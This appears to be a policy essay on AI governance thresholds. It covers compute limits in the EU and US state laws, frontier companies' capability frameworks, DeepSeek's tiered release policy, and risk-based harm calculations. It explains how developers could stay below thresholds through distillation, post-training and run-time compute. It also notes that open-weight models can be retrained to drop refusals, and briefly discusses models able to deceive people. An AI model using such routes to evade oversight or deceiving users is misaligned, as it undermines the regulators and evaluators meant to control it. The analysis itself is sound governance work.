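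The revenue tests spare small companies the cost of compliance and do not measure how dangerous a model is. The trade publication The Paypers reports that New York's duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and that penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

All five are mainly scope thresholds, since a developer that crosses one has to report, test or publish. The EU requires the most, because a developer above its threshold must also reduce systemic risks, which could delay a model's release. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three state laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

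### The veto of SB 1047

California nearly attached a much stronger consequence to the same compute threshold. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. The bill used compute only to determine which models it covered. It would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm.

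Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. His veto message argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model, regardless of how it was used, including whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

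A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same 10²⁶ threshold and does no more about small models than SB 1047 did. The main difference is that SB 53 doesn't ban the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Less therefore depends on the compute threshold, which makes such a crude measure easier to accept, although Newsom's worry about false security applies to both bills.

### The case for compute

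Heim and Koessler argue that compute is the best available way to pick out models that deserve attention. Frontier training runs cost millions of dollars, so developers plan them carefully and can calculate the total compute in advance. This gives a regulator more warning than any capability test can, and time to ask for precautions during training, such as protecting the weights from theft.

Compute can also be checked. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, and it can confirm this without seeing the model's design or training data. Epoch's difficulties arise because it has to work from public information, and they show that the public can't check a developer's claim without help from someone who has access to the records.

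Training compute is also fairly hard to game. A developer might be able to lower its model's score on a benchmark without making the model much less capable, but using less compute with the same training method generally produces a worse model. Compute also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips for a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $70 million, against $7 million for 10²⁵, so a high threshold exempts most universities and start-ups. This protection weakens over time. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, and at that rate the $70 million run would cost about $9 million after a little over six years.

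Scaling laws link training compute to danger. As developers use more compute, a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls in a regular way. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm if someone misuses them. Each of these links is loose. A small improvement in loss sometimes comes with an apparent jump in ability, and capability is an uncertain guide to harm. Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

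The European Commission gives a more practical reason for using compute. It considered it infeasible to list all the abilities that make a model general-purpose, and it wanted a test that small developers could apply easily. It therefore set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations as a sign that a model which generates language, images or video is general-purpose. Applying the threshold still requires judgement. In one of the Commission's examples, a model that used 10²⁴ operations is not general-purpose, despite exceeding the threshold, because it can only transcribe speech.

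### The case against

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, objects that the policies give no reason for choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over a higher or lower number, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Hooker also points out that small models often beat much larger ones. For example, Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5% as many parameters.

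That comparison is weaker evidence against compute thresholds than it seems, because training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. A small model trained on far more text may use as much compute as a large one trained on little. But Hooker's broader point still holds. Better data and training methods let developers get more from each operation, so a fixed compute threshold corresponds to a more capable model every year.

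#### Getting more from the same training run

Developers can improve a finished model with little additional compute. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning typically requires less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. With gains of that size, a model that used 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU line, would perform like an unimproved model that used between 4.5 × 10²⁵ and 1.8 × 10²⁶. That whole range is above the EU line, and the top of it is above California's, but the model's official compute count would hardly have changed.

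Distillation is another way to produce a capable model below a compute threshold. A developer trains a large "teacher" model and then uses its outputs to train a smaller "student". Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an analysis by a law firm, describes a student that is nearly as capable as its teacher but takes less than 10²⁵ operations to train. A threshold can still catch the first model with a new ability, because somebody has to train the teacher, but distillation then lets developers reproduce that ability with less compute. The provision that New York deleted in March would have covered some distilled models.

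#### Computation at run time

Extra computation while answering brought the small Qwen3-4B level with larger models. One way to use extra computation is to make many attempts at the same problem. Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, and the user can easily check each answer. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The model's training compute does not change, because it has had no further training.

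Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that compensates with more computation at run time. The second model would fall below every threshold in the table. Ansari reviewed the EU, US and British schemes and found that none attaches any duty to run-time computation.

The hundredfold saving is probably not available for every task. Repeated attempts help much less when nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) adds that a model at GPT-4's level, given 100,000 times as much computation at run time, might be unable to use most of it well. A developer pays for training once, but run-time computation costs money on every use, which would discourage a petty criminal more than a government.

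Regulators can't simply add run-time computation to the training total. The same model may answer one customer in a second and work for another all week, so the combined total would depend on the customer as well as the model. The measure would then lose its main advantage, which is that a developer can know it before release.

#### Small models with dangerous specialities

Newsom's objection concerns specialized models. A model trained on biological data could help design pathogens while being useless for almost everything else, and it might need relatively little compute. Executive Order 14110 addressed this with a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The state laws copied the order's general threshold but not the biological one. Heim and Koessler accept that some low-compute models could pose significant risks and expect other regulation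 to deal with part of the problem.

### Compute as a first filter

In response to these criticisms, Heim and Koessler argue that compute should serve only as an initial filter. It identifies models that deserve a closer look, and capability evaluations then determine which safeguards those models need. Duties should be milder when they depend on a cruder measure.

I think this largely answers the complaint about large, harmless models. Their developers have to do some unnecessary paperwork and testing, but a later evaluation can correct the mistake. The same answer works much less well for small, dangerous models, because a model that the filter misses never gets the evaluation that would have revealed the danger.

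How much this gap matters depends on the rest of the law. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. Article 51 also covers any model that suitable tools and benchmarks show to have high-impact capabilities, so Fenwick doubts that distillation would reliably avoid the rules. The Commission still has to find out about such a model before it can act. In California, New York and Illinois, the compute figure is part of the definition of a frontier model, so a model below 10²⁶ falls outside the definition however well it performs.

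Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a current model, argues that the leading language models have consistently been those with the most training compute, so new dangers will probably appear in the largest models first. If so, a compute threshold only needs to catch the first model that poses a new danger, which gives governments time to prepare before cheaper models with the same capabilities arrive. This is a good reason to watch large training runs, but it doesn't justify ignoring the cheaper models that follow. It also doesn't help with specialised biological models, where new dangers may not appear in the largest models first.

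Using training compute to filter which models get further testing is useful only if the further tests are reliable. Those are the same capability tests whose weaknesses make compute attractive as a substitute.

### How many models exceed the lines

Epoch's count from mid-2025 lists 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. It also names 22 that were probably below that level but that Epoch could not confidently rule out. Only two of the models with numerical estimates were above 10²⁶: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10²⁶, a figure that Epoch labels speculative.

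Those numbers are now well out of date, and the later figures are projections. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with roughly 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast 165 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval from 103 to 306, and 81 above 10²⁶, with an interval from 45 to 148. These totals include models that will not be regulated, because some developers will never offer their models in Europe or the United States and others will fall below the revenue tests.

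The number of models above each threshold rises quickly because the compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate it grows tenfold in 20 months, so the tenfold gap between the EU's threshold and California's is less than two years of growth. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

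This growth undermines one possible justification for the thresholds. When no model had reached 10²⁶ operations, nobody had experience with models trained on that much compute, so it was reasonable to ask the first developers to reach it to take extra care. Once dozens of models have passed that threshold without catastrophe, passing it is much weaker evidence that a model can do something new.

A relative threshold would rise with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule covering models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. That would keep the regulator's workload steady. But after a large enough training run, the rule would exempt new models that used as much compute as models it had previously covered, even if they were just as dangerous.

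## Capability thresholds in companies' safety frameworks

Companies describe most of their capability thresholds in words, then decide for themselves whether a model's test results fit the description. That decision can be wrong even when the tests are good, because people can disagree about what the description covers.

METR compared the twelve safety frameworks that companies had published by December 2025, checking each for nine elements and quoting the relevant passages. All twelve include deployment safeguards, some oversight and a procedure for updates. Eleven cover protecting model weights from theft. Only seven cover elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full capabilities during testing. This is the lowest count for any element, although a test with a poor harness can miss much of what a model can do. Eleven frameworks address biological or chemical weapons, ten address cyberattacks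 and six address automated AI research.

A count like this shows which subjects a company has addressed, but not how well. METR's table records both Microsoft and G42 as having capability thresholds, but Microsoft separately defines four levels of capability for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, while G42 has a single short description of biological threats.

### Biological and chemical weapons

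Some of the frameworks that METR compared have since changed. Anthropic has replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with a version 3, and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is the second version of its framework. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. In May 2026 the company still called it "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026), but by August it was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

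The thresholds for people without expert skills or large resources read as follows.

| Company and level | Whom the model helps | What they can then do | Baseline in the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 (version 2.2, since replaced) | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | Create or obtain a CBRN weapon, and deploy it | None |
| OpenAI, High | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
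| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 (version 3.0) | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" | No generative AI |
| Meta, first chemical and biological outcome | Small cells of low or moderate skill | Succeed at complex workflows, or increase the impact of a weak attack | No general-purpose AI |

The descriptions are worded similarly but cover different people and different acts. A chemistry graduate who has never worked in a laboratory is a novice by OpenAI's definition but a medium-skilled actor by Microsoft's, which gives a STEM education as its example of medium skill. OpenAI's threshold concerns making a weapon, while Anthropic's also included using it. A model that could guide someone through making a weapon but not help them use it would therefore have met OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

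The baselines differ too. OpenAI uses a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021, so a model's measured uplift does not shrink when rival models already offer the same help. But this baseline becomes harder to reproduce every year. A researcher testing uplift against it would have to keep the comparison group away from current search engines, many of which answer questions with generated text. Google DeepMind and Meta have the same difficulty because they also compare their models with conditions that no longer exist.

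Companies reserve their higher biological thresholds mostly for help to experts. Anthropic's CBRN-4 covered substantial uplift to "moderately resourced state programs", for instance through new weapon designs or much faster work. OpenAI's Critical level applies if a model can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole production process through connected equipment without human intervention. Meta's third outcome is the development of new high-impact biological weapons by highly skilled people with extensive resources.

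### Cyberattack and automated AI research

The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the company's High threshold for cybersecurity, which a model reaches when it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating entire operations against "reasonably hardened targets". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains in plainer words that a Critical model, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown flaws and work out how to use them against many well-defended systems, without a human directing it from one stage to the next.

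Meta's framework lists three cyberattack outcomes. The first is a cheaper or easier attack that causes mass casualties or significant financial loss, on a target whose security is typical of its kind. The second is large-scale fraud. In the third, which comes close to a numerical threshold, the model finds and exploits flaws in popular software that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find, on average, and does so significantly faster or at significantly lower cost than people could without frontier AI. Applying this threshold requires someone to estimate how long the team would have needed to find a flaw that the model has already found.

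The thresholds for AI research are the hardest to apply. OpenAI defines its High level as an effect equal to giving each of its researchers "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents still failed at more than half of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours. A human engineer with that record would not be highly performant, but no human engineer can attempt hundreds of tasks overnight. The definition concerns the overall effect on researchers' work, so OpenAI would have to decide how much extra volume makes up for poor reliability.

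Meta treats the ability to do an AI researcher's tasks "autonomously and consistently" as one route to losing control of AI, rather than giving AI research a separate category. In the corresponding scenario, new capabilities emerge faster than the organisation can evaluate them, so the threshold depends on the company as well as the model. The same research agent could bring about the scenario in a company with a small testing team but not in one with a large team, and a company could move away from the threshold by hiring evaluators.

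Anthropic and Google DeepMind also include cyberattack and AI research among the dangers they track, so all four American companies have roughly the same list. DeepSeek's is a little different. 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) reports that it covers cyberattack, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison, only Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's named manipulation or persuasion as a category.

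### What a company must do after crossing

OpenAI sets different requirements for its two capability levels, High and Critical. Before deploying a High model, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it must have suitable security controls while the model is still in development. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. For AI self-improvement, the High level requires only security controls. This makes some sense, since a thief who copied the weights would get the research ability without any of OpenAI's restrictions, but it means that reaching the High level does not by itself hold back a release.

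In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critic of the framework welcomed the stronger biological definitions but doubted whether the High threshold for cyberattack was low enough. He also objected to the spacing of the levels, because he worried about how quickly a model might go from High to Critical. If a company needs a year to build the safeguards for Critical models, reaching High gives it too little warning when the next model could be Critical and arrive in six months.

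Meta rates a model's risk without safeguards as critical, high, or "moderate or lower". The risk is high if deploying the model "could substantially contribute" to any of the threat scenarios Meta lists. Meta may then deploy the model only after safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. Models in the lowest group need no specific safeguards against these scenarios.

Meta rates a model critical if continued development may itself contribute substantially to a scenario, or if deployment may "uniquely enable" one in a way that Meta cannot mitigate in the proposed deployment context. The rating is supposed to describe the model before mitigation, but applying the second criterion requires judging whether mitigation would work. That judgment also depends on the release plan. A model whose risk Meta can't control as a public download might be rated only high if Meta offered it as a service on its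 own servers.

Meta may continue developing a model at the critical risk level only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". It must restrict access to the model's weights as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". The table of measures does not qualify the high level in this way, so the wording leaves more room for exceptions at the critical level, which is more dangerous.

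Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a stronger standard of safeguards when a model crossed a capability threshold, intended to reduce risk to "acceptable levels". Google DeepMind defines its critical capability levels as those at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation. METR found that both companies' documents include conditions for halting both deployment and development. None of this wording specifies how much remaining risk is acceptable.

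### From a sentence to a decision

Meta's framework describes in unusual detail how a company gets from a threshold to a release decision, a process in which the company makes choices at every step.

Setting a threshold begins with threat scenarios. Meta holds workshops where its own experts and, where it thinks appropriate, outside ones describe how someone could use a model to cause a catastrophe. An outcome qualifies only if it is plausible, catastrophic, impossible to achieve today without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or beyond remedy. Plausibility requires, among other things, a scenario that evaluators can simulate. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists nearly the same criteria, including "measurable". These criteria exclude vague fears, but they also exclude dangers that nobody knows how to measure, so those dangers get no threshold. Meta puts them on a list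 for further research.

Next, the company picks tests to represent the scenario. Meta has no fixed set and chooses tests according to the model's abilities and the latest research. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices, tested whether it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and used a public benchmark called LAB-Bench. A model may answer the benchmark questions well and still give poor help to a novice, as in the 2025 laboratory trial, so the company has to decide which result matters most. Outsiders can't fully check Meta's choice of tests because the company withholds the detailed steps in its scenarios for security reasons.

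The company also needs a warning level, a test result that prompts closer checks before a model reaches the threshold. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory calls these warning levels "yellow lines" and intolerable thresholds "red lines". Meta uses a group of comparable models to predict how a new model will perform, and brings in red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) for biology and cyberattack once the model reaches "certain levels of performance", which it doesn't specify. If Meta sets these levels too high, a dangerous model will get only routine tests.

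Companies then have to interpret the results. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the rating, mainly by considering whether the model could contribute "substantially" to a scenario. No score determines this, so they have to use judgement. OpenAI also relies on judgement. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* describes how the company combined test results with expert assessments before concluding that it could not rule out a Critical level in Astra.

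The last step is approving the release. At Meta, staff assess the risk that remains with safeguards in place, and other teams review their work. The Chief AI Officer or the Director can then ask for more tests or safeguards, or approve the model. Another passage in the framework requires the Chief AI Officer's approval for deployment, so it is unclear whether the Director can approve a model alone. Either way, the people who decide how dangerous the model is also decide whether to release it. Employees can report breaches of the framework anonymously, but the Chief AI Officer and the Director are among the recipients of every report.

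Meta promises to publish a preparedness report with each frontier release, including its rating of the model, the test results and the reasons for its decision. Outsiders can use the report to criticise the rating, but normally only around the time the model comes out.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needs one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before it goes to outside customers. Reviewers ask whether the protections together are sufficient for the model's capabilities and the access it will have. The company says that its conclusions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, wording that does not specify which decisions reach those bodies.

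### What counts as significant help

Most of the biological thresholds depend on a word such as "significantly", "meaningful" or "substantially". The natural way to measure how much a model helps novices is by their chance of success. If 2 novices in 100 can complete a difficult laboratory task with the internet alone, and 4 in 100 can do it with a model, the model has doubled their chance of success, but 96 still can't do the task, compared with 98 before. A company could honestly call this significant or insignificant, depending on whether it looked at the ratio or the difference.

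The company would also struggle to detect the effect. A trial would need about 1,140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4% at the usual 5% significance level. The largest group in the 2025 laboratory trial had 77.

Applying Google DeepMind's wording requires estimating expected harm, which depends on the success rate, how many people would try, and how much damage each success would do. A laboratory trial measures only the change in the success rate. Doubling that rate matters a great deal if hundreds of capable people want to carry out an attack, but hardly at all if nobody does.

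An expert team may already be almost certain to succeed eventually, so a model can hardly raise its chances, but it can still save the team time, money or staff. If a model helps a state weapons programme finish in 15 months instead of 24, whether that counts as substantial uplift may depend on the threshold's wording. Anthropic's CBRN-4 would probably have covered this case, since it mentioned "substantially accelerating existing processes". OpenAI's Critical threshold is about enabling an expert to develop something new, so it doesn't clearly cover a faster route to a weapon that the team could have built anyway.

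Speed also matters more to some attackers than to others. Saving nine months may not matter to a government, but it may be the only reason a small group succeeds if it expects the police to find it within a year. No framework can specify how many months of an expert's time are equivalent to one percentage point of a novice's chance of success, and the companies don't try to. They set separate thresholds for novices and experts instead, which is sensible but makes the result depend heavily on where each company puts the boundary between the two.

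### One model under five frameworks

A model might halve the time a well-funded team of PhD biologists needs to produce a known, highly dangerous agent, but be of almost no use to beginners and unable to design anything new. Five companies could reach quite different results for this model if they went only by the wording of their thresholds.

| Framework | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Below High | High concerns novices, and Critical concerns new threats or fully automated production |
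| Microsoft | Medium | The model helps existing experts with a known threat |
| Meta | High, if halving the time is a substantial contribution | The second outcome covers skilled, well-funded groups that produce known high-impact agents |
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | Below CBRN-3, possibly above CBRN-4 | CBRN-3 concerned people with basic training, but CBRN-4 included faster work by state programmes |
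| Google DeepMind | Depends on the team's funding and the expected harm | Uplift level 1 covers only actors with low to medium resources |

OpenAI's biological threshold would not stop the company from deploying this model, while Meta would have to add safeguards first. Both companies would be following their own rules, and they might agree completely about what the model can do. Under Anthropic's old scheme, the model might even have crossed the higher threshold without crossing the lower one.

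The level names add to the confusion, because a model that one company rates Critical isn't necessarily more dangerous than one that another company rates High. Microsoft would rate a model Critical if it greatly helped people with little skill to make and use a known weapon. OpenAI would rate the same model High if it helped anyone with a basic relevant background, and Meta would normally do the same.

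### Why companies prefer words to numbers

Microsoft argues that its qualitative thresholds "offer important flexibility across different models and contexts" while the science is young. Meta makes a related argument for starting from outcomes. It reasons that the catastrophes it wants to prevent will stay the same for longer than any particular model's abilities, so thresholds tied to those catastrophes should need fewer revisions.

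This is a reasonable defence, since a number can give a false impression of precision. If a company promised to add safeguards once a model doubled novices' success rate, the rule would be precise, but even a trial like the one in 2025 would be too small to show whether a model had met it. A benchmark score is easier to obtain but may have little to do with how dangerous a model is. METR noted that xAI and Magic relied heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most of the other companies.

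But this defence only explains why a framework has no numerical limit. It doesn't explain why readers should have to guess who counts as a novice. A company could keep its threshold in words and still state, before testing a model, whom it means by novices, what tools the comparison group will have, and which results would persuade it that the model had crossed the threshold. It could revise those statements when better tests appeared. If the company decides these things after seeing the results, it has the same flexibility, but it is deciding when it most wants a particular answer.

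### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek avoids part of this problem by comparing a new model with existing ones. The Chinese company releases its models' weights for anyone to download, and it published a summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), published by the business outlet Yicai, describes the policy in detail, and IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* lists the conditions for each level. DeepSeek assigns a separate level for each of its four risks, so a model could be at the lowest level for manipulation and the highest for cyberattack.

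| Level | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek must do |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety evaluations. It may then offer the model online and publish the weights |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Analyse the model against red lines, apply strict safeguards and obtain explicit approval. For open weights, also test without guardrails and consider a staged release |
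| L3 | At or above the global frontier | Analyse the model against red lines. Keep the weights private unless it can show, and record internally, a sufficient safety margin |

This scheme needs only a ranking of models, and existing tests rank models more reliably than they measure absolute danger. It also fits DeepSeek's main decision, because withholding a model will probably prevent little harm if anyone can already download a more capable one.

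The weakness of this rule is that other developers' releases can move the lines. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 on a hacking test, the best model of any kind scores 80, and DeepSeek's new model scores 65. DeepSeek's model is at L2 and needs a red-line analysis. If a rival then publishes weights that score 70, DeepSeek's model falls to L1 even though it hasn't changed. DeepSeek can also raise the line itself by publishing the 65-point model's weights, since a later model that scores 64 would then be at L1. Because nobody can recall published weights, the upper limit of L1 will tend to rise however dangerous the models become. The "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warned about is hard to avoid under such a rule, unless the safety evaluations at L1 are strict enough to stop a model by themselves.

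From L2 upwards, DeepSeek's policy also sets red lines, which limit the risk that remains after safeguards. Elsewhere, "red line" can mean a capability that no safeguard could make acceptable. To publish the weights of an L3 model, the company must show a "sufficient" margin between the remaining risk and the red line. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it will not go ahead with the release. The published accounts of the policy give no figure for the margin, and "sufficient" is as open to interpretation as "substantially" in Meta's framework.

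DeepSeek assesses a download and an online service separately, even when they use the same model. It can run filters on its website and API that block dangerous questions and answers, but those filters stay on its servers and do not come with the weights. 刘 reports that every model intended for open release must therefore be tested in all four risk areas without the service's guardrails. These tests are a better guide to an open release than tests of the website, since a model that looks safe online because a filter catches 99 dangerous requests in 100 may answer all 100 on a user's own computer.

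Removing the filters reproduces only a determined attacker's first step, because anyone with the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing. Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that DeepSeek hired to assess its V4 Pro model, found large safety improvements between the April and August versions, but warned that malicious users with enough technical knowledge could get around the mechanisms behind them. Hoje Macau's *Modelo da DeepSeek ultrapassou tentativas de desactivação* (2026) reports that DeepSeek promised not to review, change or veto the findings. An estimate of the risk remaining after an open release has to allow for such users, and safeguards they can remove should count for little in the L3 safety margin.

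DeepSeek distinguishes between what a model can do and what it tends to do. It considers a model that can deceive people but shows no tendency to do so different from one that does deceive them. This distinction is reasonable for a company that controls its own service. It is less reassuring for downloadable weights, because whoever retrains a model can change its tendencies and keep its abilities.

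An ethics committee of at least seven people must approve the open release of any model at L2 or above. Its members come from DeepSeek's management and from its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it invites outside experts if it thinks they are needed. The committee also oversees the whole policy. As at Meta, the company that wants to release the model appoints the people who judge whether the release is safe.

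## Thresholds stated as risk or harm

A capability threshold that depends on the word "substantially" doesn't specify how much extra harm a company would tolerate. A risk threshold has to state that amount as a probability and a severity. For example, a regulator might allow a model to create at most a 1% chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. Multiplying the probability by the severity gives the expected harm, here 10 deaths a year, which can be used to compare a likely small harm with an unlikely large one.

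Risk has more than one official meaning. As Ziosi and colleagues point out, the general management standard ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which includes opportunities. The safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines it as the probability and severity of harm to people. A deployment threshold needs the second definition, because under the first a company could count the revenue it might lose by delaying a release as a risk.

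A developer can apply a risk threshold directly, by estimating a model's risk and comparing it with the limit. It can also work out in advance which capabilities would raise the risk above the limit, and set its capability thresholds there. Koessler and colleagues preferred this indirect method for the time being, because estimates of a particular model's risk are too unreliable to base a release decision on. The indirect method needs the same kind of estimate, but the developer makes it earlier, before a finished model is ready for release.

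### What nuclear power and aviation can check

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for a reactor is at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year. American and European regulators expect any catastrophic failure in a large passenger aircraft to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours.

Engineers can't fly a prototype for a billion hours, so they measure how often individual parts fail and design the aircraft so that several must fail together to cause a catastrophe. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Airlines then report faults in service, including the many that hurt nobody, so engineers can check whether the parts are as reliable as they assumed.

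Nuclear engineers do much the same, and they have a record of accidents. If each of the world's roughly 400 reactors just met the American benchmark, one would suffer core damage about every 25 years. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima all happened within 32 years, which suggests some reactors fell short of the benchmark.

The risk of AI misuse is harder to break into parts than the risk of a nuclear plant failing, because attackers deliberately look for weak points. No regulator has settled how much of this risk the public should bear, as nuclear regulators did for reactors. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object that AI companies and safety organisations have instead set their own risk tolerances, skewed by talk of an arms race, and have bypassed democratic processes. They want AI models in defence and safety-critical systems to meet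 the risk thresholds already established there. This is workable for a model that helps run a reactor, since engineers can treat it as one more component. But a limit on core damage can't be used to decide how much a chatbot may help someone planning an attack.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, using imaginary numbers, that 200 groups a year attempt a biological attack, that each has a 0.1% chance of success, and that each success kills 10,000 people. The expected harm is 200 × 0.001 × 10,000 = 2,000 deaths a year. There would be one successful attack about every five years.

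A company now releases a model that raises each group's chance of success.

| Uplift | Chance of success | Expected deaths per year | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 2,000 | 0 |
| 1.4 times | 0.14% | 2,800 | 800 |
| 3 times | 0.3% | 6,000 | 4,000 |

If the law allows a model to add at most 1,000 expected deaths a year, an uplift of 3 exceeds the limit and an uplift of 1.4 does not. The limit falls at an uplift of 1.5, so the regulator has turned its risk threshold into a capability threshold.

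The figure of 1.4 was the pooled estimate from the 2025 laboratory trial with novices, and its interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62. The model would prevent 520 deaths a year at the lower end of that interval and add 3,240 at the upper end. Choosing another limit would not help the regulator, because any limit up to 3,240 would still fall inside this range.

The result depends just as much on the other numbers. If only 20 groups a year make an attempt, the baseline is 200 deaths, and a model would need an uplift of 6 to reach the limit. The model may also lead more people to try. With 300 attempts instead of 200 and an uplift of 1.4, expected deaths rise to 4,200, which is 2,200 more than the original baseline of 2,000.

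Waiting for real attacks would not settle the matter either. Over ten years, the regulator should expect two successful attacks without the model and 2.8 with an uplift of 1.4. The chance of a decade with no successful attacks is about 6% with the model and 14% without it. The regulator would have only two or three attacks to learn from, whereas an aviation regulator gets information from millions of uneventful flights.

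### A common minimum for cyberattack

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), Anterola, Ball and colleagues tried to turn the differing thresholds of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI into a common minimum that outsiders could check. Any company could still set a stricter threshold.

For the misuse of AI, they use the same multiplication as in the example above, but repeat it for each kind of attack:

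expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

They start from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and divide it among ten kinds of attack. Phishing for login details, for instance, accounts for $80 billion, based on 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and a cost of $10,000 per success. They then assume that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add 20% more attempts, of which 12% would succeed. Those 16 million extra attempts would cause $19.2 billion of extra harm (16 million × 0.12 × $10,000). Over all ten kinds of attack, the extra harm comes to $67.9 billion a year.

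Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm by an exposure factor that depends on how the model is deployed. The factor is 1 for a public API, 2 for open weights, and far below 1 when the developer vets its customers.

| Form of deployment | Extra harm per year |
|---|---|
| Open weights | $135.8 billion |
| Public API | $67.9 billion |
| Public API with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| API for vetted customers | $0.32 billion |
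| Internal use only | Under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare these figures with a reference level of $1 billion, borrowed from California's SB 53. To get below it, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows. Measuring harm usefully allows a single limit to produce different results for a downloadable model and a restricted service. But the researchers acknowledge that their exposure factors are unsourced guesses, and they describe the 1.5% as a target for auditors to test.

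They also set the benefit of AI to defenders at zero. About $50 billion of the total comes from phishing, common malware and similar high-volume crime, where they think defensive AI is most mature. If defenders offset all of that, about $18 billion would remain. Nearly all of the remainder depends on a 60% success rate for break-ins at large companies, taken from a simulated attack. Multiplying expert estimates for the separate phases of such a break-in gives a success rate of 8.4%, which would cut the original total to about $52 billion.

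The calculation also applies the higher success rate only to the added attempts. If the existing 80 million phishing attempts succeeded 12% of the time instead of 10%, that would add another $16 billion.

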